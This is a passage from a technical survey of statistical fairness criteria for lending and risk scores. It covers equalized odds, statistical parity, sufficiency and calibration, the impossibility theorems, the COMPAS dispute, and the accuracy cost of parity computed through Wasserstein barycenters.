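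When the attribute is age, the separate cut-offs become a curve. To approve 80% of the applicants of each age who would repay, the lender sets the cut-off for that age at the score that 80% of those applicants exceed. If the scores of applicants who would repay follow Example B, the cut-off rises from 45.8 for the youngest to 52.7 for the oldest.

The outcome can be continuous too, such as the amount a borrower repays. Equalized odds then requires the output to be independent of the attribute among people with the same outcome:

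P(Ŷ ≤ t | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ ≤ t | Y = y), for all t and almost every y and a

*A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning* (2022) expresses conditional independence as a maximal correlation of 0 between output and attribute, given the outcome. For scores, requiring only equal average outputs across attribute values among people with the same outcome is a weaker condition, just as mean parity is weaker than independence.

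Even a sensible forecast usually fails the full condition. Suppose a lender predicts repayments from income, and older applicants earn more. Among people who end up repaying the same amount, the older ones will tend to have had higher forecasts. Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, studied a linear model in which the attribute affects the outcome through one measured input and one hidden factor. Unless all the relevant noise is normally distributed, no linear predictor that uses the input can satisfy equalized odds, even with unlimited data. They also proved that, under mild assumptions, a predictor can satisfy the criterion without ignoring its inputs if it adds random noise. But the theorem does not guarantee that such a predictor will be accurate, and the added noise may lead to different prices for two identical customers.

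### Guessing the attribute

To measure violations of equalized odds for a score, one could estimate the distribution of the score for every combination of outcome and group, which is difficult. Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan (2020), in *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification*, reverse the problem. They train one classifier to guess a person's group from the outcome alone, and another to guess it from the outcome and the output together. If the output is independent of the group given the outcome, the second classifier should do no better than the first. The average improvement estimates the conditional mutual information:

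I(Ŷ, A | Y) ≈ (1/n) Σ log( ρ(aᵢ | yᵢ, ŷᵢ) / ρ(aᵢ | yᵢ) )

where ρ is the probability that a classifier gives to the person's true group.

For example, the lender's original decisions satisfied equal opportunity but not equalized odds. Group a makes up 80 of the 150 applicants who would default (53%), but 20 of the 25 would-be defaulters the lender approved (80%). Each approved defaulter from group a therefore contributes log(0.80/0.53), or 0.41. Applicants who would repay contribute nothing, because group a makes up 80% of both those approved and those rejected. The average contribution over all 300 applicants is 0.015. Steinberg and colleagues divide this by the largest possible value to get a scale from 0 to 1, on which the lender scores 0.026.

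In simulations with 1,000 artificial people, the index was approximately 0 for a fair score and 0.89 when one group's scores were shifted. It was 0.32 when only the spread of the scores differed between groups, a difference that comparing averages would miss. The index depends on the quality of the classifiers. When the second classifier does no better than the first, the score may be fair or the classifier may be bad, and Steinberg and colleagues admit that it is difficult to tell which. Their method also works only for attributes with a finite number of values.

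### FairReweighing

In *FairReweighing*, Xi and Yu (2025) extend the index to continuous attributes by replacing the classifiers with two linear regressions that predict the attribute. (One formula uses the output instead of the outcome in the first regression, probably by mistake, since that would measure sufficiency.) They assume that the regression errors follow bell curves of constant width. The index then equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two regressions' typical errors, so it can detect only straight-line relationships. If older and younger applicants are treated alike and only the middle-aged do worse, as in Example A, the index can be 0.

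To reduce violations, Xi and Yu give each training record a weight before any learning takes place:

W(a, y) = P(a) P(y) / P(a, y)

Records with rare combinations of attribute and outcome get larger weights. In the lender's data, each person from group b who would repay gets a weight of 1.67, and each who would default gets 0.71. The corresponding weights for group a are 0.83 and 1.25. In the weighted data, half of each group repays, so group membership no longer helps predict repayment. For a continuous attribute or outcome, the method estimates the probabilities by counting similar records or by adding up bell curves.

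Xi and Yu prove that their method guarantees equalized odds on the training data if the other inputs are independent of the attribute given the outcome. The guarantee covers only the easy case, because any algorithm that uses only those inputs would also satisfy equalized odds under that condition. The experiments are more informative, since real inputs rarely meet the condition. On the US crime data, again with the share of Black residents as the attribute, a linear model gave the following results on new data, averaged over 20 random splits.

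| Method | Dependence given the outcome | R² |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.205 | 0.632 |
| FairReweighing, similar records | 0.011 | 0.532 |
| FairReweighing, bell curves | 0.013 | 0.538 |
| A method for statistical parity | 0.048 | 0.548 |
| A method for individual fairness | 0.055 | 0.553 |
| A method for fair pairwise comparisons | 0.077 | 0.474 |

In terms of correlation, the first reduction is from about 0.58 to 0.15, and it lowered the variance explained by a tenth. Xi and Yu point out that the comparison favours FairReweighing because the other methods are designed for other criteria. Another test used data from 22,407 law students to predict first-year grades, with race as a two-valued attribute. The version based on similar records cut the index from 0.028 to 0.009, and R² rose from 0.526 to 0.543.

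### Legitimate factors and causal paths

Equalized odds allows the output to vary with the attribute if the outcome explains the variation. The same idea works with other explanations. Conditional statistical parity requires independence among people who are alike in some legitimate factors L:

P(Ŷ ∈ B | L = l, A = a) = P(Ŷ ∈ B | L = l)

If L is income, the lender may approve more older applicants because they earn more, but among people with the same income it must approve the same share at every age. Whether a lender passes depends heavily on the choice of L. The lender that approved everyone in the north of the city and nobody else would pass if L were the neighbourhood, although redlining works this way.

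Statistics on outcomes and scores cannot settle which factors a score may legitimately use. Hardt and colleagues show this with two imaginary cases. In one, the best score combines an applicant's financial record with something that merely reveals race, such as the languages spoken at home. In the other, repayment depends only on wealth, which differs by race, and the best score is wealth itself. Only the first looks like racial profiling, yet the score, the outcome and race can have the same joint distribution in both cases. Both scores then violate equalized odds, and no other criterion based only on these three quantities could distinguish the cases.

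Causal criteria add assumptions about what influences what. Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, start from a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, in which the user marks each path from the attribute to the outcome as allowed or not allowed. For example, age may affect a prediction of reoffending through the number of prior offences, but not directly. Earlier causal criteria compared pairs of attribute values, which is impractical for age because there are infinitely many pairs. Edström and colleagues use derivatives instead. For a predictor f, an attribute a with a forbidden direct effect and a legitimate factor w, they require

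∂f/∂a = 0 and ∂f/∂w = ∂E[Y | inputs]/∂w

The first condition removes the direct effect of age. For a longer forbidden path, the product of the derivatives along its arrows must be 0. The second condition requires the prediction to respond to prior offences exactly as the outcome does. Without it, prior offences could become a proxy for age. In a simulation, removing the direct effect of the attribute changed the effects of two correlated inputs from about 1 to about 0.5 each, because the inputs had become partial proxies for the attribute.

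Both conditions can hold only if the effect of the legitimate factor does not itself depend on the attribute:

∂²E[Y | inputs]/∂a∂w = 0

If an extra prior offence raises the risk more for young people than for old people, a predictor that ignores age cannot reproduce that difference. Edström and colleagues call the condition a strong assumption. When it fails, their training method penalises violations of both requirements and lets the user weigh one against the other.

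The method was tested on data about defendants whose risk of reoffending had been assessed by COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts. Race, sex and age could influence predictions only through prior offences and the severity of the charge.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Forbidden direct effects | Distortion of allowed effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Direct effects penalised | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
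| Both conditions penalised | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Penalising both preserved the allowed effects much better, and the two corrected predictors differed in accuracy by no more than the margin of error. But the result depends on how accurate the diagram is. Police records of prior offences reflect earlier policing, so a path that the user marks as legitimate may carry the bias that the criterion should remove.

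### When the recorded outcome is biased

The outcome has the same problem, which is the central objection to equal opportunity and equalized odds. In the earlier example of uneven policing, the algorithm that satisfied equalized odds in the arrest records labels 80% of actual reoffenders dangerous in one group but only 40% in the other.

There is good evidence that arrests are a biased record of offending. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, cite surveys in which white Americans were at least as likely as black Americans to use or sell drugs, though black Americans were more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) found that the chance of arrest also varies with the offender's race for violent crimes, for which many researchers had considered arrests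 more reliable. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) concludes that COMPAS is biased as a measure of reoffending but not as a measure of rearrest.

In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. ProPublica's critics replied that error rates will differ when rearrest rates do. Fogliato and colleagues asked what would follow if the two groups reoffended equally often, but the police had missed reoffenders amounting to 12% of the white defendants. Under most assumptions about the scores of these missed reoffenders, the racial gaps in error rates would be larger than ProPublica reported. Researchers cannot tell from the records alone which assumption is right.

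*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) notes that equal opportunity requires data on true positives, who in lending are people who received a loan and repaid it. A lender records repayment only for applicants it approved, so if it judges its past decisions by these records, its true positive rate is 100% in every group, however many applicants it rejected who would have repaid.

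Hardt and colleagues advise users to choose reliable outcomes and to treat a violation of their criteria as a reason to investigate rather than as proof of unfairness. Blum and Stangl (2019) give a stronger reply in *Recovering from Biased Data*, where they prove that imposing equal opportunity on biased records can lead to the classifier that most accurately predicts the true outcomes.

Suppose that groups a and b each have 100 applicants, of whom 50 would repay. The best possible classifier approves 50 people in each group, 40 who would repay and 10 who would default. Suppose also that the records wrongly list a random half of group b's repayers as defaulters. Only 20 of the 50 people the best classifier approves in group b now appear to have repaid, so an algorithm that only minimises errors would refuse the whole group. Requiring equal opportunity prevents this. The best classifier approves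 20 of the 25 recorded repayers in group b, or 80%, the same rate as in group a. It satisfies equal opportunity on the biased records, and it makes fewer recorded errors than the other classifiers that do. Requiring equalized odds would rule it out, because it appears to approve 40% of group b's defaulters (30 of 75) and only 20% of group a's.

The proof assumes that errors in the records are random within each group. If all 25 mislabelled repayers were among the 40 whom the best classifier approves, it would appear to approve only 15 of the 25 recorded repayers and would fail equal opportunity. Arrest records are likely to violate this assumption, because police patrol some neighbourhoods more than others and an algorithm may use the neighbourhood as an input.

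Blum and Stangl also assume that the groups have equal base rates and that the best classifier approves the same share of each, so it satisfies statistical parity as well. Parity doesn't use the biased records and can rule out a classifier that refuses everyone in group b, but Blum and Stangl show that equal opportunity recovers the best classifier under a wider range of biases. Their result covers two groups, one of which has accurate records. With a continuous attribute such as age, the records may be wrong to a different degree at every age, and there may be no age group whose records are known to be accurate.

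## When statistical parity and equal opportunity can hold together

The best classifier in Blum and Stangl's model satisfied both equal opportunity and statistical parity, but their two groups had equal base rates. When base rates differ, parity can still hold together with equal opportunity, but it usually can't hold with equalized odds and never can with sufficiency. These results follow from short calculations, although several published versions leave out a condition.

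### Parity and equalized odds

Let TPR be the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate, the share of would-be defaulters whom the lender approves. Under equalized odds, neither depends on the attribute, so the approval rate at a is

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = TPR × P(Y = 1 | A = a) + FPR × (1 − P(Y = 1 | A = a))

= FPR + (TPR − FPR) × P(Y = 1 | A = a)

Parity requires the left-hand side to be constant, so either the base rate is constant too or TPR equals FPR. In the second case, repayers and defaulters have the same chance of a loan, so the lender's decisions do not distinguish between them. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) also examines parity through the two error rates.

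In the four-band example, the equalized-odds rule approves 80% of repayers and 40% of defaulters in both groups. With base rates of 60% and 30%, it approves 64% of group a and 52% of group b. This gap of 12 percentage points equals the difference between TPR and FPR (0.4) times the difference between the base rates (0.3). So under equalized odds, a lender moves further from parity as it gets better at distinguishing repayers from defaulters.

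The same calculation applies to a score at every cut-off. If base rates differ, a score that satisfies both criteria must have TPR equal to FPR at each cut-off, so it contains no information about the outcome. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) points out that making a representation independent of the attribute rules out equalized odds, while making it independent of the attribute given the outcome rules out parity.

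### Parity and equal opportunity

Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates, so false positive rates can differ between groups to equalize the overall approval rates, as statistical parity requires. Suppose 50% of applicants in group 1 and 25% in group 2 would repay, and the lender approves 80% of repayers and half of all applicants in each group. Both criteria then hold, with false positive rates of 20% in group 1 and 40% in group 2.

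| Per 100 applicants | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 50 | 25 |
| Would repay, approved | 40 | 20 |
| Would default | 50 | 75 |
| Would default, approved | 10 | 30 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 40% |

Both criteria hold, but a would-be defaulter is twice as likely to get a loan in group 2. In general, with approval rate s and base rate p(a),

FPR(a) = (s − TPR × p(a)) / (1 − p(a))

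When both criteria hold, the groups have the same selection rate s and the same true positive rate TPR. If the lender does better than chance, TPR is greater than s, and the group with the lower base rate always has the higher false positive rate.

Who loses depends on how selection affects people. The lender loses money on 30 defaults in group 2, compared with 10 in group 1. If default harms the borrower, three times as many people in group 2 are harmed. Applicants in group 1 who would default could object that the lender refuses 80% of them but only 60% of such applicants in group 2. Repayers in group 2 also risk a self-fulfilling prophecy, because only 40% of the approved applicants in their group repay.

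The complaint is more serious when selection is a penalty. Suppose the positive outcome is reoffending, and a court detains the people an algorithm selects. With the same numbers, the court detains 20% of those who would not reoffend in group 1 and 40% in group 2, although group 2 reoffends half as often.

There is also a limit on the share of repayers the lender can approve. Because the false positive rate cannot be negative, TPR can be at most s divided by the highest base rate. The earlier base rates by age run from 33% at the median age to 83% for the youngest and oldest applicants, so a lender that approves half of the applicants at every age can approve at most 60% of repayers. To reach that limit, it would have to refuse every defaulter among the very youngest and oldest while approving 45% of defaulters at the median age.

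### More than two outcomes

The conflict between parity and equalized odds depends on the outcome being yes or no. Suppose that borrowers can repay nothing (Y = 0), part of the loan (Y = 1) or all of it (Y = 2), and that the lender approves 20%, 50% and 80% of these applicants respectively, whatever their group. In one group, a third of applicants fall into each category. In the other, half would repay nothing and half would repay everything. The approval rates are

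(1/3)(0.2) + (1/3)(0.5) + (1/3)(0.8) = 0.5

(1/2)(0.2) + 0(0.5) + (1/2)(0.8) = 0.5

Both criteria hold, even though the groups have different outcomes and the decision is informative. The second group has more bad risks and more good ones, and the two differences cancel. Shares of 40%, 20% and 40% would also give 0.5, so the result does not depend on nobody in that group repaying in part.

If a larger share of one group repays at least part of the loan, and a larger share also repays all of it, then a lender whose approval rate rises with the amount repaid must approve a larger share of that group, so the differences cannot cancel. Cancellation is also harder for age than for two groups, because it has to work at every age. With three outcomes, if the share repaying in part is plotted against the share repaying in full, the points for all ages would have to lie on one straight line.

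Published statements of the result differ on this condition. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* assumes a binary outcome. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) extends the analysis to more than two outcomes and says that parity and equalized odds can coexist under strict conditions. Del Barrio and colleagues claim that the conflict holds for outcomes of any kind, but the example above contradicts this. Their short general proof starts from a different condition, that output and outcome are independent given the attribute, but their separate derivation for binary outcomes is correct. Hertweck and colleagues say that only one of parity, equalized odds and sufficiency can hold except in "highly constrained cases", but they don't specify these cases.

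Hutchinson and Mitchell found that Petersen and Novick, who described equalized odds in 1976, dismissed it partly because they thought it required equal base rates. They were mistaken, because the lender's 80% and 40% rule satisfies equalized odds even though the groups' base rates differ.

### Parity and sufficiency

Parity and sufficiency conflict whenever base rates differ. To see why, average the chance of repayment over all outputs:

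P(Y = 1 | A = a) = Σ P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, A = a) × P(Ŷ = ŷ | A = a)

Sufficiency means that the first factor does not depend on a, and parity means that the second does not. Hence

P(Y = 1 | A = a) = Σ P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ) × P(Ŷ = ŷ) = P(Y = 1)

and the base rate is the same for everyone. For a continuous score, an integral replaces the sum, and the equality holds for almost every a. The proof also works with any set of outcomes in place of Y = 1, so a third outcome is no escape.

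A useless predictor, such as a lottery for loans, satisfies statistical parity and equalized odds. It violates sufficiency when base rates differ, because approved applicants from the group with the higher base rate repay more often.

A weaker condition, usually called predictive parity, is compatible with statistical parity. It requires approved applicants to repay equally often in each group, but sets no requirement for refused applicants. Del Barrio and colleagues show that the true positive rates must then be in inverse proportion to the base rates. With base rates of 50% and 25%, a lender could approve 25 of 100 applicants in each group, of whom 20 repay. It would approve 40% of reliable borrowers in group 1 and 80% in group 2, so this time those in the group with the higher base rate are at a disadvantage. Sufficiency fails because 40% of refused applicants in group 1 would have repaid,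 compared with 7% in group 2.

### Sufficiency and error rates

The best-known impossibility results do not involve parity. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider a score between 0 and 1 that predicts a yes-or-no outcome, and require three things:

- Calibration within groups: among people in each group with a score of v, a share v have a positive outcome.
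- Balance for the positive class: people with a positive outcome have the same average score in each group.
- Balance for the negative class: the same holds for people with a negative outcome.

They prove that all three can hold only if base rates are equal or perfect prediction is possible. Let x be the average score of people with a negative outcome and y that of people with a positive one. By calibration, a group's average score equals its base rate. For the lender's two groups this gives

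0.4x + 0.6y = 0.6

0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, a perfect score. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and have many solutions. For a continuous attribute such as age, there is one equation for each value, but two values with different base rates are enough for the proof.

The theorem also covers sufficiency and equalized odds. If a score satisfies sufficiency, replacing each of its values with the share of positive outcomes among people with that value makes it calibrated. If the original score also satisfies equalized odds, so does the new one, and equalized odds implies both balance conditions.

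Kleinberg and colleagues add that, when base rates differ, groups cannot have the same overall average score if the scores are calibrated or if they satisfy both balance conditions. The second claim has an exception, because giving everyone a score of 0.5 satisfies both balance conditions and gives every group the same average.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, works with decisions instead of scores. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of selected people with a positive outcome, and p the base rate. Then

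FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The lender in the first example has a TPR of two thirds and a PPV of 80% in both groups, and the formula reproduces its unequal false positive rates of 25% and 7%. Equal opportunity and predictive parity can therefore both hold when base rates differ.

Chouldechova concludes that if PPV is equal and base rates differ, the groups cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same true positive rate. One exception is a lender that approves no defaulters and, say, half of the repayers in each group. Its PPV would be 100% and its error rates would be equal across groups, though it would not be a perfect predictor. Sufficiency would still fail, because refused applicants from the two groups would not be equally likely to repay.

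### The COMPAS dispute

The disagreement over COMPAS was partly about which of these criteria to apply. ProPublica compared error rates and found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk. Among defendants who did reoffend, black defendants were about half as likely as white defendants to be rated low-risk. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity, and Flores and colleagues replied that it was calibrated.

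Chouldechova reanalysed ProPublica's data on 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that both sides had described the tool correctly. COMPAS was approximately calibrated and satisfied predictive parity at cut-offs of 4 or more on its ten-point scale, but its error rates differed at every cut-off. The differences were still large at a cut-off of 7, higher than the cut-off of 4 that ProPublica had used and some critics had called too low.

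The recorded reoffending rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. By Chouldechova's formula, if PPV is equal for both groups, the ratio of FPR to TPR must be 1.63 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. COMPAS also identified a larger share of black reoffenders than of white reoffenders, which widened the gap in false positive rates. Changing the cut-off could not have equalised both error rates while preserving predictive parity.

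The consequences depend on how courts use the score. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives high-risk defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups equals the gap in false positive rates times the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. If the false positive rate is 20 percentage points higher for black defendants and the penalties differ by 12 months, then among defendants who would not reoffend, black defendants would serve 2.4 months more on average than white defendants. The formula shows why such a gap occurs, but which criterion to give up is a moral question.

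### Darlington's correlations

Darlington had reached a similar result in 1971, using correlations, which do not require groups. Let ρ(A, Y) be the correlation between attribute and outcome, ρ(Ŷ, Y) that between output and outcome, and ρ(A, Ŷ) that between attribute and output. Hutchinson and Mitchell match three of Darlington's four definitions of a fair test to modern criteria:

- Sufficiency: ρ(A, Ŷ) = ρ(A, Y) / ρ(Ŷ, Y)
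- Equalized odds: ρ(A, Ŷ) = ρ(A, Y) × ρ(Ŷ, Y)
- Statistical parity: ρ(A, Ŷ) = 0

Under the first definition, the attribute and the outcome have no partial correlation controlling for the output. Under the second, the attribute and the output have no partial correlation controlling for the outcome. The remaining definition, based on Thorndike's work, requires ρ(A, Ŷ) to equal ρ(A, Y).

Suppose the amount repaid has a correlation of 0.3 with age and 0.6 with the lender's score. The score's correlation with age must then be 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 for sufficiency, 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for equalized odds and 0 for parity. The table shows how these requirements change with the score's accuracy.

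| Correlation of score with outcome | Sufficiency | Thorndike | Equalized odds | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

A less accurate score must depend more on age to satisfy sufficiency, but less to satisfy equalized odds. No score whose correlation with the outcome is below 0.3 can satisfy sufficiency, because its correlation with age would have to be above 1. When the score is perfect, the first three criteria agree, but parity is impossible because the score is as correlated with age as the outcome is.

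Darlington proved that the first definition and Thorndike's conflict unless the test is perfect or the attribute is uncorrelated with the outcome. Kleinberg and colleagues found the same two exceptions 45 years later. Thorndike's value is the geometric mean of the values for sufficiency and equalized odds. Darlington did not consider this a reason to recommend it, warning that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody".

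Conditions on correlations are equivalent to the modern criteria only if attribute, output and outcome are jointly normal. In that case, parity and equalized odds can hold together only if the outcome is independent of either the attribute or the output, so the exception possible with more than two outcomes does not apply. Without joint normality, a correlation condition and the matching criterion can each hold without the other. Variables can be dependent even when their correlation is zero, as in Example A, and Hutchinson and Mitchell note that a score can satisfy sufficiency without satisfying Darlington's version of it.

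### How much a tolerance helps

A small tolerance can remove the conflict if base rates are similar. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves bounds that are proportional to the tolerances. For decisions, suppose that approval rates, true positive rates and false positive rates may each differ between two groups by at most ε. In both groups,

|TPR − FPR| ≤ 2ε / (difference in base rates)

The table gives the resulting limit on how far TPR can exceed FPR, in percentage points.

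| Tolerance ε | Base rates 10 points apart | 20 points apart | 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 40 | 20 | 13 |
| 5 points | No limit | 50 | 33 |
| 10 points | No limit | No limit | 67 |

With a single cut-off in the four-band example, the lender's TPR was 60 points above its FPR in group a and 30 points above it in group b. The base rates are 30 points apart, so with a tolerance of 5 points the lender would have to give up almost half of its ability to tell repayers from defaulters in group a.

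Tolerances help less when the two criteria are parity and calibration. *The Pokémon Theorem* shows that the difference in base rates cannot exceed the difference in average scores plus the difference in calibration error. If base rates are 30 points apart, the two tolerances must therefore add up to at least 30 points, and making the score less accurate does not lower that minimum.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a predictor can approximately satisfy calibration and the two balance conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. With a relative tolerance of 1%, "nearly equal" means within 10.5 percentage points. With a tolerance of 5%, it means within 32 points, so the theorem does not constrain the lender. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) proves another approximate result, for calibration and two constraints on error costs, and notes that its bound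 is not meant to be tight.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that these theorems have made practitioners too pessimistic. They first consider false positive rates, false negative rates (1 − TPR) and overall accuracy. If each may differ between groups by at most γ, and base rates differ by d, the share of all combinations of the two error rates that are feasible is

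4γ/d − 4γ²/d²

With a tolerance of 5 points and base rates 20 points apart, this is 75%. The figure is less encouraging than it looks because it includes useless predictors, such as one with both error rates at 50%, and because the combinations a lender can achieve depend on its data.

When PPV replaces accuracy, there is no simple formula, so Bell and colleagues counted solutions on a grid of possible rates. Raising the tolerance from 0 to 10 points increased the number of solutions from 3,640 to 199,314. At a tolerance of 5 points, they found many solutions as long as base rates differed by less than 20 points, and more when base rates were near 50%.

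They then searched five real datasets for selections of people that kept the differences in all three rates within the limits when 30% of those selected were false positives. In Taiwanese loan data, where 21% of women and 24% of men had a positive outcome, such selections existed at every size tested. In diabetes data, where 90% of women and 45% of men had a positive outcome, they existed only for selections of 5% to 10% of the sample. In data from a Ukrainian school test in German, where the figures were 27% in rural areas and 9% in urban areas, there were none.

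The program that searched for these selections used everyone's true outcome, which a lender does not know. The experiments therefore show that suitable selections exist, but a trained model may not be able to find them. The experiments also did not require statistical parity, so they are not evidence that parity is easy to combine with the other criteria.

The apparent size of the conflict also depends on how people are grouped. Bell and colleagues point out that dividing groups further, for example by race as well as sex, can increase the largest difference in base rates but never reduce it. The same is true of dividing age bands. In the earlier version of Example A, where the lender approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters at every age, the younger and older halves both have a base rate of 50%, so parity, equalized odds and sufficiency all hold exactly between them. But base rates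 at exact ages differ by up to 50 points, and approval rates range from 40% to 70%. To satisfy parity and equalized odds within 5 points at every age, the lender would have to reduce the gap between its TPR and FPR at the median age from 60 points to at most 20.

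## What independence costs in accuracy

When outcomes vary with the attribute, predictions that satisfy parity are usually less accurate than the best available ones. For squared error, the smallest possible loss under parity has an exact formula if the predictor may use the attribute. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) and *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning* (Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet, 2020) independently prove this formula.

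### The barycenter theorem

Let η be the best prediction, which is the average outcome among people with the same inputs and the same attribute. The mean squared error of any other predictor splits into two parts:

E[(Y − Ŷ)²] = E[(Y − η)²] + E[(η − Ŷ)²]

No predictor can reduce the first part. The second part, the average squared change from the best prediction, is the cost of fairness.

Write μ_a for the law of η among people with attribute value a. By the theorem, the least cost of full independence is

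min over ν of E[ W₂(μ_A, ν)² ]

The law ν that attains this minimum is the Wasserstein barycenter, the law closest on average to all the conditional laws.

No fair predictor can lose less accuracy, because its outputs must have the same distribution ν at every attribute value. At each value a, pairing each person's best prediction with their fair one gives a coupling of μ_a and ν, so the average squared gap is at least W₂(μ_a, ν)². For scores, pairing equal ranks minimizes this gap, so a predictor that matches ranks attains the bound.

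The barycenter is easy to calculate from quantile functions. Let Q_a(u) be the best prediction at rank u among people with attribute value a. The number closest to all the Q_a(u), in average squared distance, is their average. Hence

Q̄(u) = E[Q_A(u)]

cost = ∫₀¹ Var(Q_A(u)) du

The cost is therefore the variance, across attribute values, of the predictions for people of equal rank.

### Matching ranks

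The fair prediction for one person takes four steps:

1. Calculate the person's best prediction.
2. Find its rank among people with the same attribute value.
3. Look up the best prediction at that rank for every attribute value.
4. Average these predictions, weighting each attribute value by how common it is.

Suppose the best prediction is 60 for an applicant at the 70th percentile of group a and 48 for one at the 70th percentile of group b. Group a makes up two thirds of the applicants, so both receive a prediction of (2/3) × 60 + (1/3) × 48 = 56.

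Chzhen and colleagues treat such numbers as salaries and point out that paying a matched pair fairly can cost an employer more. Here the pair's total pay rises from 108 to 112, but the whole payroll stays the same. Group a has two people at each rank for every one in group b, so for every two people in group a who lose 4 each, one person in group b gains 8.

Rank matching never changes the order of people within a group. *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (Xu and Strohmer, 2022) presents this as an answer to the worry that a lender could satisfy parity by choosing carelessly from one group. The most accurate fair predictor always favours the strongest candidates in each group.

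A lender can apply the same steps to any score it already has, even if that score is not the best prediction. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) notes that, among all methods that give every group the same score distribution, these steps change the scores least in average squared distance. For yes-or-no outcomes, Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, cite a result showing that applying a cut-off to the fair score gives the most accurate decisions that satisfy parity.

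### Fifteen points in Example B

Now treat Example B as the law of the best prediction. At age a, the prediction at rank u is

Q_a(u) = 50 + 12a + (5 + 6a)z

where z is the standard normal value at rank u. Averaging over ages gives 56 + 8z, so the barycenter is normal with mean 56 and standard deviation 8. At a fixed rank, the variance across ages is (12 + 6z)² × Var(A), and Var(A) is 1/12. Since z has mean 0 and variance 1, averaging over ranks gives

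cost = (12² + 6²)/12 = 12 + 3 = 15

The 12 is the variance of the mean across ages, and the 3 is the variance of the standard deviation across ages. The same split holds whenever the conditional distributions differ only in location and scale.

Mean parity costs 12. Let m(a) be the average best prediction at age a, and let c be the common average that mean parity requires. The average of a square is at least the square of the average, so

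E[(η − Ŷ)² | A = a] ≥ (m(a) − c)²

Averaged over ages, the right-hand side is at least Var(m(A)) = 12. The lender attains this minimum by adding 6 − 12a to everyone's prediction, which doesn't change the spread at each age. Le Gouic and colleagues' theorem gives the same answer for finitely many groups, because it also covers predictors whose average output may vary only within a set limit.

With age bands, the corresponding loss in accuracy from requiring equal averages is the variance of the band averages, which is 12(1 − 1/k²) for k equal bands.

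| Requirement | Added squared error |
|---|---|
| Equal averages in the younger and older halves | 9 |
| Same distribution in both halves | About 11 |
| Mean parity at every age | 12 |
| Full independence from age | 15 |
| Same prediction for everyone | 79 |

Most of the loss in accuracy comes from closing the gap in averages, which all these criteria require to some extent. Going from mean parity to full independence adds only 3 to that loss.

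The loss of accuracy varies widely with age and rank. At age a it is 180(a − 0.5)², which is 0 at the median age and 45 for the youngest and oldest applicants. Two standard deviations below the average, the prediction is 40 at every age, so nothing needs to change. The loss is 12 at the median rank and 48 two standard deviations above the average.

*Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) shows that if outcomes differ between groups, every predictor with parity has a large error on at least one of them. Average outcomes for the youngest and the oldest applicants are 12 points apart. Parity requires the same average prediction for both groups, so that average is at least 6 points off for one of them, and the average squared error for that group is at least 36.

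### What a continuous attribute requires

Chzhen and colleagues and Le Gouic and colleagues prove their theorems for a finite number of groups. Xu and Strohmer extend the result to continuous attributes, including attributes with several dimensions. For a score and an attribute such as age, the calculation above relies on these conditions:

- The predictor may use the exact attribute, and may be any function of it and the inputs.
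- The best prediction has a finite variance, so that the average squared distance to the barycenter is finite.
- At almost every age, no single value of the best prediction has positive probability. Otherwise people tie for a rank, and the predictor has to separate them at random.

Example B meets the second and third conditions because its conditional distributions are normal. The first condition is the hardest to meet in practice, because a lender would have to know the distribution of predictions at each exact age, even though it may have only one applicant of that age.

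### Paying for part of the way

A lender that finds 15 too expensive can settle for less than full independence. Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*, measure unfairness by the average squared Wasserstein distance to the barycenter, which is also 15 in Example B before any correction. They then ask for the most accurate predictor that keeps at most a share α of it. The answer is a weighted average of the best prediction and the fully fair one:

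Ŷ_α = √α × η + (1 − √α) × Ŷ₀

cost = (1 − √α)² × (cost of full independence)

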